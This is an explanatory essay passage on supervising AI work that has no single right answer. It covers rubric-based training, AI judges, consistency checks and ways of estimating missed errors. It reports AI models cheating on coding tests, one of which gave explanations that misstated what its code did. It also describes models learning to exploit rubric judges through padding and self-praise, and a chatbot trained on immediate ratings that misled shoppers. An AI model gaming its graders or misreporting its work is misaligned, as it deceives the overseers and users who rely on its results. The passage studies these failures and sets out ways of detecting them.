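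Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to recognise. At first peralice thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged the model for cheating, because its explanations of its solutions seemed honest. But the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Anyone who accepted the work based on the explanations alone would have been misled.

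Cheating can also inflate a model's test results. The coding company Cursor ran a benchmark of software repairs in several programming languages under a standard and a strict set-up. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91% of the tests under the standard set-up and 82% under the strict one. If it would have passed every test under the standard set-up that it passed under the strict one, about one in ten of its standard passes depended on the weaker controls.

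Cursor says that its own model's standard score on a related benchmark reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. A copied fix may work, but the score exaggerates how well the model would handle a new bug, for which there is no fix to copy.

These results make it hard to argue that misbehaviour is confined to loosely judged work. But the rates on impossible tasks are a poor guide to how often models cheat in everyday programming, where an honest solution usually exists. Researchers could measure these rates only because the tasks have clear rules. Writing a slogan has no such rules, so nobody can make the task impossible and count how often a model cheats. The lack of a similar figure for advertising therefore doesn't mean that models misbehave less there.

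### Is writing easy to supervise?

Bowkis and colleagues count writing as easy to supervise, which is reasonable when only the reader's reaction matters, since readers know whether a joke made them laugh. But suppose a model writes in a charity's newsletter, "Your gifts brought clean water to 4,000 families last year." A donor can immediately say whether the sentence is moving, but can't tell from reading it whether the gifts reached 4,000 families or 400.

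Bowkis and colleagues could reply that the number of families isn't a fuzzy question, because it has a right answer that someone at the charity only has to look up, and that the rest of the newsletter is still easy to judge. This is a good reply for names, dates and figures. If a wrong number gets through, it's because nobody checked it, not because the flaw was hard to recognise.

The reply is weaker when accuracy is a matter of judgement. A summary can get every figure right and still claim more than the evidence supports. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study of research reports, one of the two people who checked the AI judge's verdicts disagreed with more than a third of the serious ones. If people looking for this flaw disagree, a casual reader is unlikely to judge it reliably.

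People's judgement of writing can also be biased in the way Bowkis and colleagues' definition requires. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people found the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory more informative than the one that debunked it. They apparently judged how informative the text felt, which is easy to do but doesn't tell them whether it was true. The same reader can therefore easily supervise a paragraph for enjoyment but may find it hard to supervise for accuracy.

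### Do reviewers stay alert?

People seem to rely less on AI when they can see its mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues) describes an experiment in which 577 people could use AI to make diagrams. The researchers introduced errors at rates of 10, 30 or 50%, on either easier or harder tasks. People who saw more errors used the AI less. To the researchers' surprise, errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

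The experiment measured how much people used the AI, not whether they noticed each error, but it suggests a problem for loosely judged work. If a chatbot's summaries are wrong 30% of the time and readers notice only a tenth of the errors, it will seem to be wrong 3% of the time. Readers who base their trust on the errors they see may then trust it as much as a chatbot that really is wrong only 3% of the time. Anthis and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be worth testing directly.

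Rarer errors can also make it harder to keep reviewers alert. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by the business researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In it, when AI is almost always right, reviewers spend nearly all their effort confirming good work, and an organisation has to pay them more to keep checking carefully.

A simplified calculation, which is not Bastani and Cachon's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer receives a payment for every output that doesn't later turn out to be flawed. Someone who skips the check risks losing the payment only if the output is flawed and the flaw comes to light. For a reviewer who cares only about money, and who would catch every flaw by checking, the payment has to be at least

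c ÷ (p × s)

Here c is the cost of the effort to check one output, p is the share of outputs that are flawed, and s is the share of missed flaws that later come to light. If a check costs £1, 10% of outputs are flawed and every missed flaw comes to light, a payment of £10 is enough. If better AI reduces the share of flawed outputs to 1%, the payment rises to £100. If, also, only one in ten missed flaws comes to light, it rises to £1,000.

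Real reviewers have other reasons to be careful, such as pride in their work, although Wharton doubts that professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails. The calculation suggests that loosely judged work has the bigger problem. Its errors may be no rarer than those in code, but the reviewer is much less likely to face consequences for missing them. A test suite doesn't have this weakness, because it runs the same checks on every program, however many have passed before.

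Wharton adds that oversight takes less effort when people can predict where the AI will fail. A programmer can start with the tests that failed, but someone reading a fluent summary has no similar clue about which sentence to check. A newer model may not produce even the few awkward phrases that used to make people suspicious.

### Why false legal citations come to light

Some of the best-known AI errors come from courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. The judge ordered the man's lawyers to produce them and later fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

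The mistake came to light largely because of how courts work. The airline's lawyers had good reason to look for errors in the brief and could search a legal database for each decision it cited. The judge could then demand an explanation and publish a ruling that journalists could report.

Suppose a company's lawyer had instead cited the same invented decisions in a private memo advising a manager not to sue a supplier. The manager would probably trust the lawyer, and the supplier would never see the memo. If the company gave up a claim it would have won, perhaps nobody would ever find out.

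This makes lists of known incidents a poor guide to where errors are most common. Suppose 1% of 10,000 court filings and 1% of 10,000 private memos contain an invented decision. If someone checks 60% of the filings but only 1% of the memos, they will find about 60 bad filings and one bad memo. The filings will look 60 times worse, although the error rate is the same. So a lack of scandals about private memos or personal advice is only weak evidence that they contain few errors.

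Even in court filings, the known AI errors probably overrepresent invented decisions, because a quick search exposes them. Someone has to read a real decision to discover that a brief misstates it, and a busy opponent may check only that the decision exists.

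## Can AI judges and rubrics stand in for a right answer?

Searching a legal database can show whether a court decision exists, but there is no similar way to check whether a paragraph of advice is good. Developers who train models on tasks like giving advice increasingly write a rubric for each request and have an AI judge score the answers against it. The rubric replaces one vague question, such as which answer someone likes better, with a dozen narrower ones, some of which have right answers. Models improve with this training, but they also learn to raise their scores in ways that don't make their answers better.

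### How a rubric becomes a score

First, an expert or another language model writes the weighted criteria for a request. Next, the model in training writes several answers, and an AI judge decides yes or no on each criterion for each answer. The score is a weighted share:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Some rubrics also list unwanted features, and an answer earns points for avoiding them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average for that request.

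Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. A short answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. A much longer answer also warns about the kidneys, but wrongly claims that taking ibuprofen with food stops it from raising blood pressure.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
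| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names an alternative painkiller | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes no false medical claim | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 (77%) | 12 (92%) |

The long answer wins even though the judge marked every criterion correctly. It would lose if the last criterion were weighted above 3.

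A low weight for avoiding errors is realistic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from its rubrics. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead someone is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

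### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, once with a cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same rubrics. The training did not use the panel's marks.

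The researchers checked the model every 25 training steps. They took the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this the *exploitation rate*. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the whole panel rejects 39 points' worth, the rate is 39%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as deserved if even one panel member accepts it.

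| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the new credit. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's levelled off. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

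A judge that agrees with the panel on 83% of ordinary answers may be less reliable when used in training, because training favours the answers that the judge overrates. Its accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training.

The judges erred in three main ways, each responsible for about a third of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Suppose a criterion asks the answer to explain that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, especially in people who take diuretics. A judge might:

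- accept an answer that mentions the kidneys but not diuretics, which meets only part of the criterion (36.0% of cases)
- accept an answer that only advises discussing the risks with a doctor, and assume that this covers the kidneys (34.6%)
- accept a remark that ibuprofen can affect other organs, which is on the right topic but isn't the required claim (29.4%)

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

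Rubric training still produced real gains. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the original model scored 21.4 out of 100. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3, then fell to 27.7. The paper gives this loss as a quarter of the gain, but its own scores make it about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that until the end of training.

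Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They let the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. But the gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the criteria themselves are wrong.

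The same test suggests that people who already know what they want could simply show the model their criteria instead of training it on them. The panel judged that the untrained model met about 75% of the medical criteria by weight when it could read them. When it couldn't read them, training with the weak judge never got it above 38%.

### The same judges without the rubric

In the most important comparison, the panel of three models judged answers to 500 questions from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them.

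Their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As in the ibuprofen example, the model earned points by adding material and lost few for the errors in it. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the fault is in the rubric.

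The reversal is less clear-cut than that, though. The judges without rubrics were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medicine, but it counts against the kind of answer that the training produced. The result might have been closer if the judges had simply been asked to pick the better answer. Also, no doctors compared the two models' answers.

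How errors are counted also matters. Answers that met more of the criteria for including specific content contained more false claims, but mostly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false hardly changed. Someone looking for ideas to discuss with a doctor might prefer the longer answer, while someone who acts on every sentence would be safer with the shorter one.

Rubrics that penalise more errors may match overall judgements better. In HealthBench's rubrics, 22.5% of the weight is for things a response should avoid. Verdicts with and without those rubrics agreed on 58.5% of questions, compared with 27.8% for rubrics like those used in training. The questions also differed, so the penalties may not fully explain the gap, and nobody has yet retrained the model with heavier penalties to test this.

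A better judge still helps. With one, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one bias at a time. An ordinary AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus if the answer contained an irrelevant feature, which was certain words, a phrase of blessing, a particular layout or praise for the answer itself.

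The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. It learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. They suspect that in the other two, the model produced the feature too rarely to learn that doing so was rewarded.

The exploitation started as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in the instruction task. It tended to start sooner when the feature happened to accompany good answers early in training. A developer who checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed the self-praise.

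The damage could be severe. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Ordinary rubric training raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. But some of the affected models hardly declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark marked by another AI judge, perhaps because that judge rewarded the same tricks.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs and compares early answers with late ones. It found roughly when the exploitation began in all six runs, whereas a monitor that examined each step separately missed three. The agent doesn't correct the exploitation it finds. The planted biases were also simpler than a real judge's, so the study is better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it happens.

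### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignored a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Leaving out 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, marked answers to separate test questions. Late in training, the stronger judge's scores were up to 3 points higher with dropout than without it on HealthBench-Hard, and up to 7 points higher on the science benchmark ResearchQA.

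Several criteria in a rubric may cover nearly the same thing, so a trick can still work when only one of them is left out. Dropping such criteria together, a method called Block Dropout, improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones produced worse results than ordinary training.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the largest science run, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the dropout run averaged 57.4 late in training. A developer who knew when to stop would therefore have gained more from stopping early than from dropout, and could use both.

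*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts. One AI agent writes a bad answer that earns full marks, an AI judge confirms that it's bad, and another agent revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but put it in Asia earned full marks under the original rubric.

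The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go. Models trained with them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But most of the test questions were about knowledge, reasoning, maths, code or safety. On ordinary chat, the repaired rubrics were right only 68.5% of the time. Mistakes by the judge that confirms the defects can also end up in the rubric.

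*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests rubrics but doesn't offer a remedy. Its 169 tasks require conclusions that the supplied evidence can't support. One requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials. An AI-written rubric rewarded the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug doesn't work. An answer giving this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

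The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. In 8 to 26% of cases, another model could write an unsupported answer that scored at least as well as the honest one. On 45 harder tasks, they told three of the models to write rubrics that reward faithfulness to the evidence. This lowered the failure rates, but they were still 22 to 49%.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. For one set of rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 decided which answers were unsupported, and 76% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Rubrics based on a careful list of what the evidence did and didn't allow had no failures on the 45 harder tasks, but such a list is a form of ground truth that somebody has to work out first.

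### Can AI judges assess taste?

All of these methods rely on AI judges, and it's hard to say how good the judges are where taste matters, partly because it's unclear which people to compare them with. In the fiction contest that Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe, experts and general readers often preferred different passages, so a judge that agreed with one group would often disagree with the other.

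Early language models judged writing poorly by expert standards. *Fabula* (2026) cites research which found that, as of late 2023, they couldn't evaluate writing with tests designed for creative work. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, chosen so that neither text had an advantage in grammar, accuracy or length. Standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Reward models that reasoned before choosing did considerably better, but general-purpose AI judges were still unreliable.

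AI judges also tend to favour AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people gave similar ratings to human and AI stories on 11 qualities, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories. Epoch AI likewise found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

A rubric reduces this bias only partly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one of Google's Gemma models overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, though Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was fairly low on criteria that were easier to verify, which suggests it would be worse in matters of taste.

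The tests of RubricArmor illustrate the preference for length. After one model trained with a rival method's rubrics, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to a fixed competitor's 40.0% of the time, up from 27.7%. With a statistical correction for length, the rate rose only from 28.9% to 31.9%, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain had come with longer answers.

AI judges look better when compared with hurried human raters. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI judges agreed with experts on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries much more than paid crowd workers did. On fluency, both the judges and the crowd workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

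*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that an AI judge of research ideas agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. This result covers just ten pairs of reports. The experts' agreement is also a low standard for the judge to beat, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

### Do more judges help?

Developers often ask several AI judges to vote, but this helps much less if the judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

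independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they came from three different companies, they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

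*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Using a different type of system may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built to make decisions repeated many of the language models' errors.

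This makes the unanimous verdicts of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel less reassuring. In a separate check against human experts, the strong training judge did about as well as the panel's members, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. Panel errors explain the results with the weak judge less convincingly, because the exploitation rate under that judge kept rising and the model's HealthBench score eventually fell.

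Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. A developer can do this for medical facts, but for slogans the trusted answers would only be somebody's preferences.

### Beyond medicine and science

The exact exploitation rates probably don't apply to advertising copy, fiction or personal advice, because they come from small models, with one training run per condition, in subjects where most criteria are about specific facts. But in other kinds of writing too, it's easier to list what to include than what to avoid. A rubric for wedding speeches might list a story about the couple, thanks to the parents and a joke. A model trained on it could learn to put all three into every speech, even if the speech is tedious.

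It's also harder to judge whether a speech is funny than whether it thanks the parents, because humour is a matter of taste. If the training judge rates a speech as funny and the panel doesn't, researchers can't say that the model has exploited an error, since the two may just have different tastes.

A little direct evidence suggests that the damage can reach writing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model scored 4.5 on a writing benchmark. After ordinary rubric training on medical questions it scored 4.1, and after training with the self-praise bias it scored 3.3. AI judges also gave these scores, so human readers might have seen a smaller or larger difference.

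Rubrics are more promising for the factual parts of loosely judged work. For the face cream advertisement, a rubric can include a separate item on whether there is evidence for the claim about wrinkles. Rubrics can also be a better training signal than a single overall rating. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which rubrics improved HealthBench results by up to 31% over such ratings.

People can also read a rubric, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model. A pharmacist who looked at the ibuprofen rubric could quickly see that a false claim loses one point while mentioning the kidneys earns three, and could change the weights before training began.

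## What can be checked when there is no right answer?

A pharmacist can correct the ibuprofen rubric because some claims about ibuprofen are false. Facts alone can't settle whether someone should leave a job or which slogan is best, but a reviewer can still catch a model contradicting itself and check the factual claims that most advice and slogans contain.

### Asking the question another way

If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives the second outcome only 40%, a tester can tell before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general test. A tester picks questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then looks for answers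 that break the relation.

The test works even on systems that outplay every human. Rotating or mirroring certain chess positions doesn't change who is winning, but it sometimes changed the chess engine Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. Fluri and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

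For personal advice, an irrelevant detail shouldn't change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole and four models from different companies:

| What the researchers changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (they repeated the question) | 4 to 13%, depending on the model |
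| A detail that didn't matter, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| The point of view or style in which someone told the same story | 24.3% |

Irrelevant details therefore made little difference beyond the models' ordinary randomness. Anyone who tests a chatbot this way without first repeating the unchanged question a few times may mistake randomness for bias. The format of the question mattered even more than the narrator. The three formats differed in details such as whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, and a model gave the same verdict in all three in only 35.7% of cases.

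A changed verdict is weaker evidence of a mistake here than in chess, because a reader may reasonably judge a story differently when it is told in the third person. Still, two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5. Each kept the same verdict in at least nine of ten scenarios when they were reworded. Changing the demographic details of the people involved altered DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict in three of ten scenarios, or one of ten when it reasoned first. These figures are rough because there were so few scenarios.

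A model can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. One that told every user they were right would never change its verdict because of the weather. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a less extreme case. They trained a small Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged to be better:

| Behaviour on separate tests | Before training | After training |
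|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options came in the other order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

A developer who tested only the order of the options would have reported a large improvement.

Consistency still has some value as evidence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that some consistency scores correlated strongly with forecasting accuracy. But reducing one kind of inconsistency may not reduce others. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but those between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

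These tests need only a few extra questions and no expert, so an ordinary user can run one before acting on advice. For example, someone who has quarrelled with their sister can open a new conversation and tell the story from her side, which is the idea behind ELEPHANT's two-sided test.

### Checking the parts that have right answers

In an advertisement, such as the one for the face cream, a reviewer can ask for evidence of each factual claim and treat the rest as a matter of taste. In a summary, the reviewer can find the source passage behind each claim and check that the claim is no broader than the passage. To find omissions, they have to list the source's main findings and look for each one in the summary, which takes nearly as long as reading the source without the summary.

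AI can do some of the tracing. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent scientific papers and tested 12 AI reviewing systems. Some of the errors misrepresented a cited paper, for example by reversing its conclusion. In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%.

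Even with the cited papers open, the system caught only 53.3% of the citation errors in machine learning, slightly less than the best systems that didn't have to open the papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models' training had covered that literature better. If so, retrieval should help most with documents that weren't in a model's training data, such as a company's internal reports.

A reviewer who doesn't have time to check every claim can start with those most likely to be wrong. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by how likely they were to contain errors. Checking the riskiest 20% would catch an estimated 40% of major errors, twice as many as checking a random 20%. Checking the riskiest 40% would catch an estimated 63%. AI models decided what counted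 as an error, so the true figures could differ.

Product designers can make AI output easier to check. In *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, the consultant Husain (2026) describes a tool that wrote medical reports of fifty pages or more for injured workers' compensation claims. To trust a report, the doctor had to go back through the patient's whole file. Husain advised the founder to have the tool list its findings first, each with a link to the page it came from. In his sketch, the tool also flags that one examiner recorded a leg test as positive and another as negative. The doctor settles such conflicts and checks the findings before the tool writes the report from them.

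For a tool that writes PE lessons, Husain suggests starting from a plan that other teachers already use and marking the few changes, so that a teacher can judge two edits instead of a whole lesson. Both ideas seem sensible, but Husain gives no measurements of how many more errors users catch. A teacher who trusts the original plan may also miss a problem that was already in it.

### Waiting for the outcome

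Some advice can't be judged when it is given but is easy to judge six months later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training a shopping chatbot. In ordinary RLHF, someone rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so the chatbot can earn a good rating by making a product sound better than it is. In RLHS, the conversation is rated only after a second model has simulated what happens next, such as the customer discovering that their new television doesn't have the 8K resolution they wanted.

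The researchers trained Llama-3-8B both ways, using another language model in place of the raters, and then tested the resulting models on 200 people. Participants had to buy a product with a particular feature, or buy nothing, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
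| Satisfaction after learning how the purchase turned out (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the choice served the participant (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, participants were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one chatbot had misled many of them. A company that collected only those satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

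Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulated outcomes are partly wrong, because the chatbot can't influence them by being persuasive. This removes one reason to mislead people, but it doesn't make the simulation accurate. A television's resolution is a fact that can be checked, but a model simulating what happens after someone leaves a job has to make up the following year. If that model usually predicts that quitting ends well, training will reward advice to quit.

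Real outcomes avoid that problem but take longer to collect. A chatbot could ask users six weeks later what happened, although many won't reply. Suppose 1,000 people followed its advice about a landlord, 200 answered and 150 of those were pleased. The advice seems to have worked for 75% of them, but if only half of the other 800 were pleased, the true figure for all 1,000 is 55%.

Follow-up also can't show what would have happened without the advice. A developer could get some evidence of this by randomly giving similar users different versions of the advice and comparing how they fare, though that raises ethical questions when the advice is about a marriage. Individual users can more easily ask the chatbot for a prediction they can check, such as whether the landlord will return the deposit within a month.

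### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they missed without knowing the right answers. Suppose they check the same report separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's errors, so they probably found about a third of all the errors. If their 10 errors are a third of the total, there are about 30:

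total errors ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 4 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. The reviewers have found 18 different errors (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain. The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If the reviewers catch shares p and q of e errors, they find pe and qe. If they work independently, they have about pqe errors in common, and pe × qe ÷ pqe = e.

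The estimate is rough because there are so few errors. It would have been 40 if one fewer error had been on both lists, and 24 if one more had. Klazar proves that the formula is usually close when a text has very many errors, but the proof gives no guarantee for a text with 30. Software engineers have used similar estimates to decide when to stop inspecting a document, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says such estimates need at least four inspectors for suitable results.

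More seriously, the reviewers may share blind spots. Suppose the report also contains 30 widened claims that neither reviewer would ever notice. One reviewer would still find 12 errors and the other 10, with 4 in common, so they would still estimate 30 errors when the report contains 60.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the second reviewer also reports two false alarms, the formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 4 = 36. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where counting animals from genetic samples can go wrong because a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody finds again. The estimate is also too high if one reviewer looks mainly for wrong figures and the other for weak arguments, since their lists will hardly overlap.

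Two AI reviewers will probably underestimate the number of errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. A person and an AI make a better pair for finding errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs.

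Planting errors is an alternative that needs only one reviewer. If an editor adds 20 errors to a copy of a report and the reviewer finds 15 of them, the reviewer seems to catch about 75%. If the reviewer also found 30 real errors, the report probably contained about 40 in total. Planting can also reveal a kind of error that the reviewer tends to miss, if the editor thinks to plant it.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the reviewer catches 75% of planted spelling mistakes but only 25% of the real errors, the 30 real errors they found imply a total of 120, not 40. Someone also has to remove the planted errors from the final version, which is easy to forget, just as the game studios forgot to remove their AI paintings.

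*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used known errors to test two AI reviewers. They caught 12.1% of 145 errors in manuscripts, and 22.2% when told to verify the content. With the ordinary prompt, neither caught any case in which the text had reversed a trend. An author who received a favourable review from either model would have learned little about whether the paper was right.

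### Panels, critics and debates

For questions of taste, a panel can show whether there is a shared standard. Suppose ten editors rate two slogans from 1 to 5. All ten give the first a 3, while five give the second a 5 and five give it a 1. Both slogans average 3, so reporting only the average would hide the difference, even though an advertiser might well prefer the slogan that half the editors loved.

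In the *Delphi method*, a panel of experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of each other's views and then revise their own. Disagreement that remains after this is less likely to come from an oversight. Recording disagreement question by question helps, because experts may agree on one part of a judgement and not another. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people sorted 100 pieces of AI advice by whom it blamed. They agreed 66.1% of the time when they had five categories, but 88.7% when they only had to say whether it blamed the person asking.

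Panels take several people's time, and agreement doesn't prove that they're right. Adding AI members is cheap and may be reasonable. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a larger Gemma model agreed with each of three experts on argument quality roughly as much as the experts agreed with each other. But Kohli found that nine models can be worth little more than two independent opinions.

An AI critic can help a human reviewer by pointing out possible errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' best systems caught 70.6% of all errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those planted in machine learning papers. The choice of critic matters a great deal. When the researchers asked only for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of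 the problems reported in the unaltered papers were false alarms.

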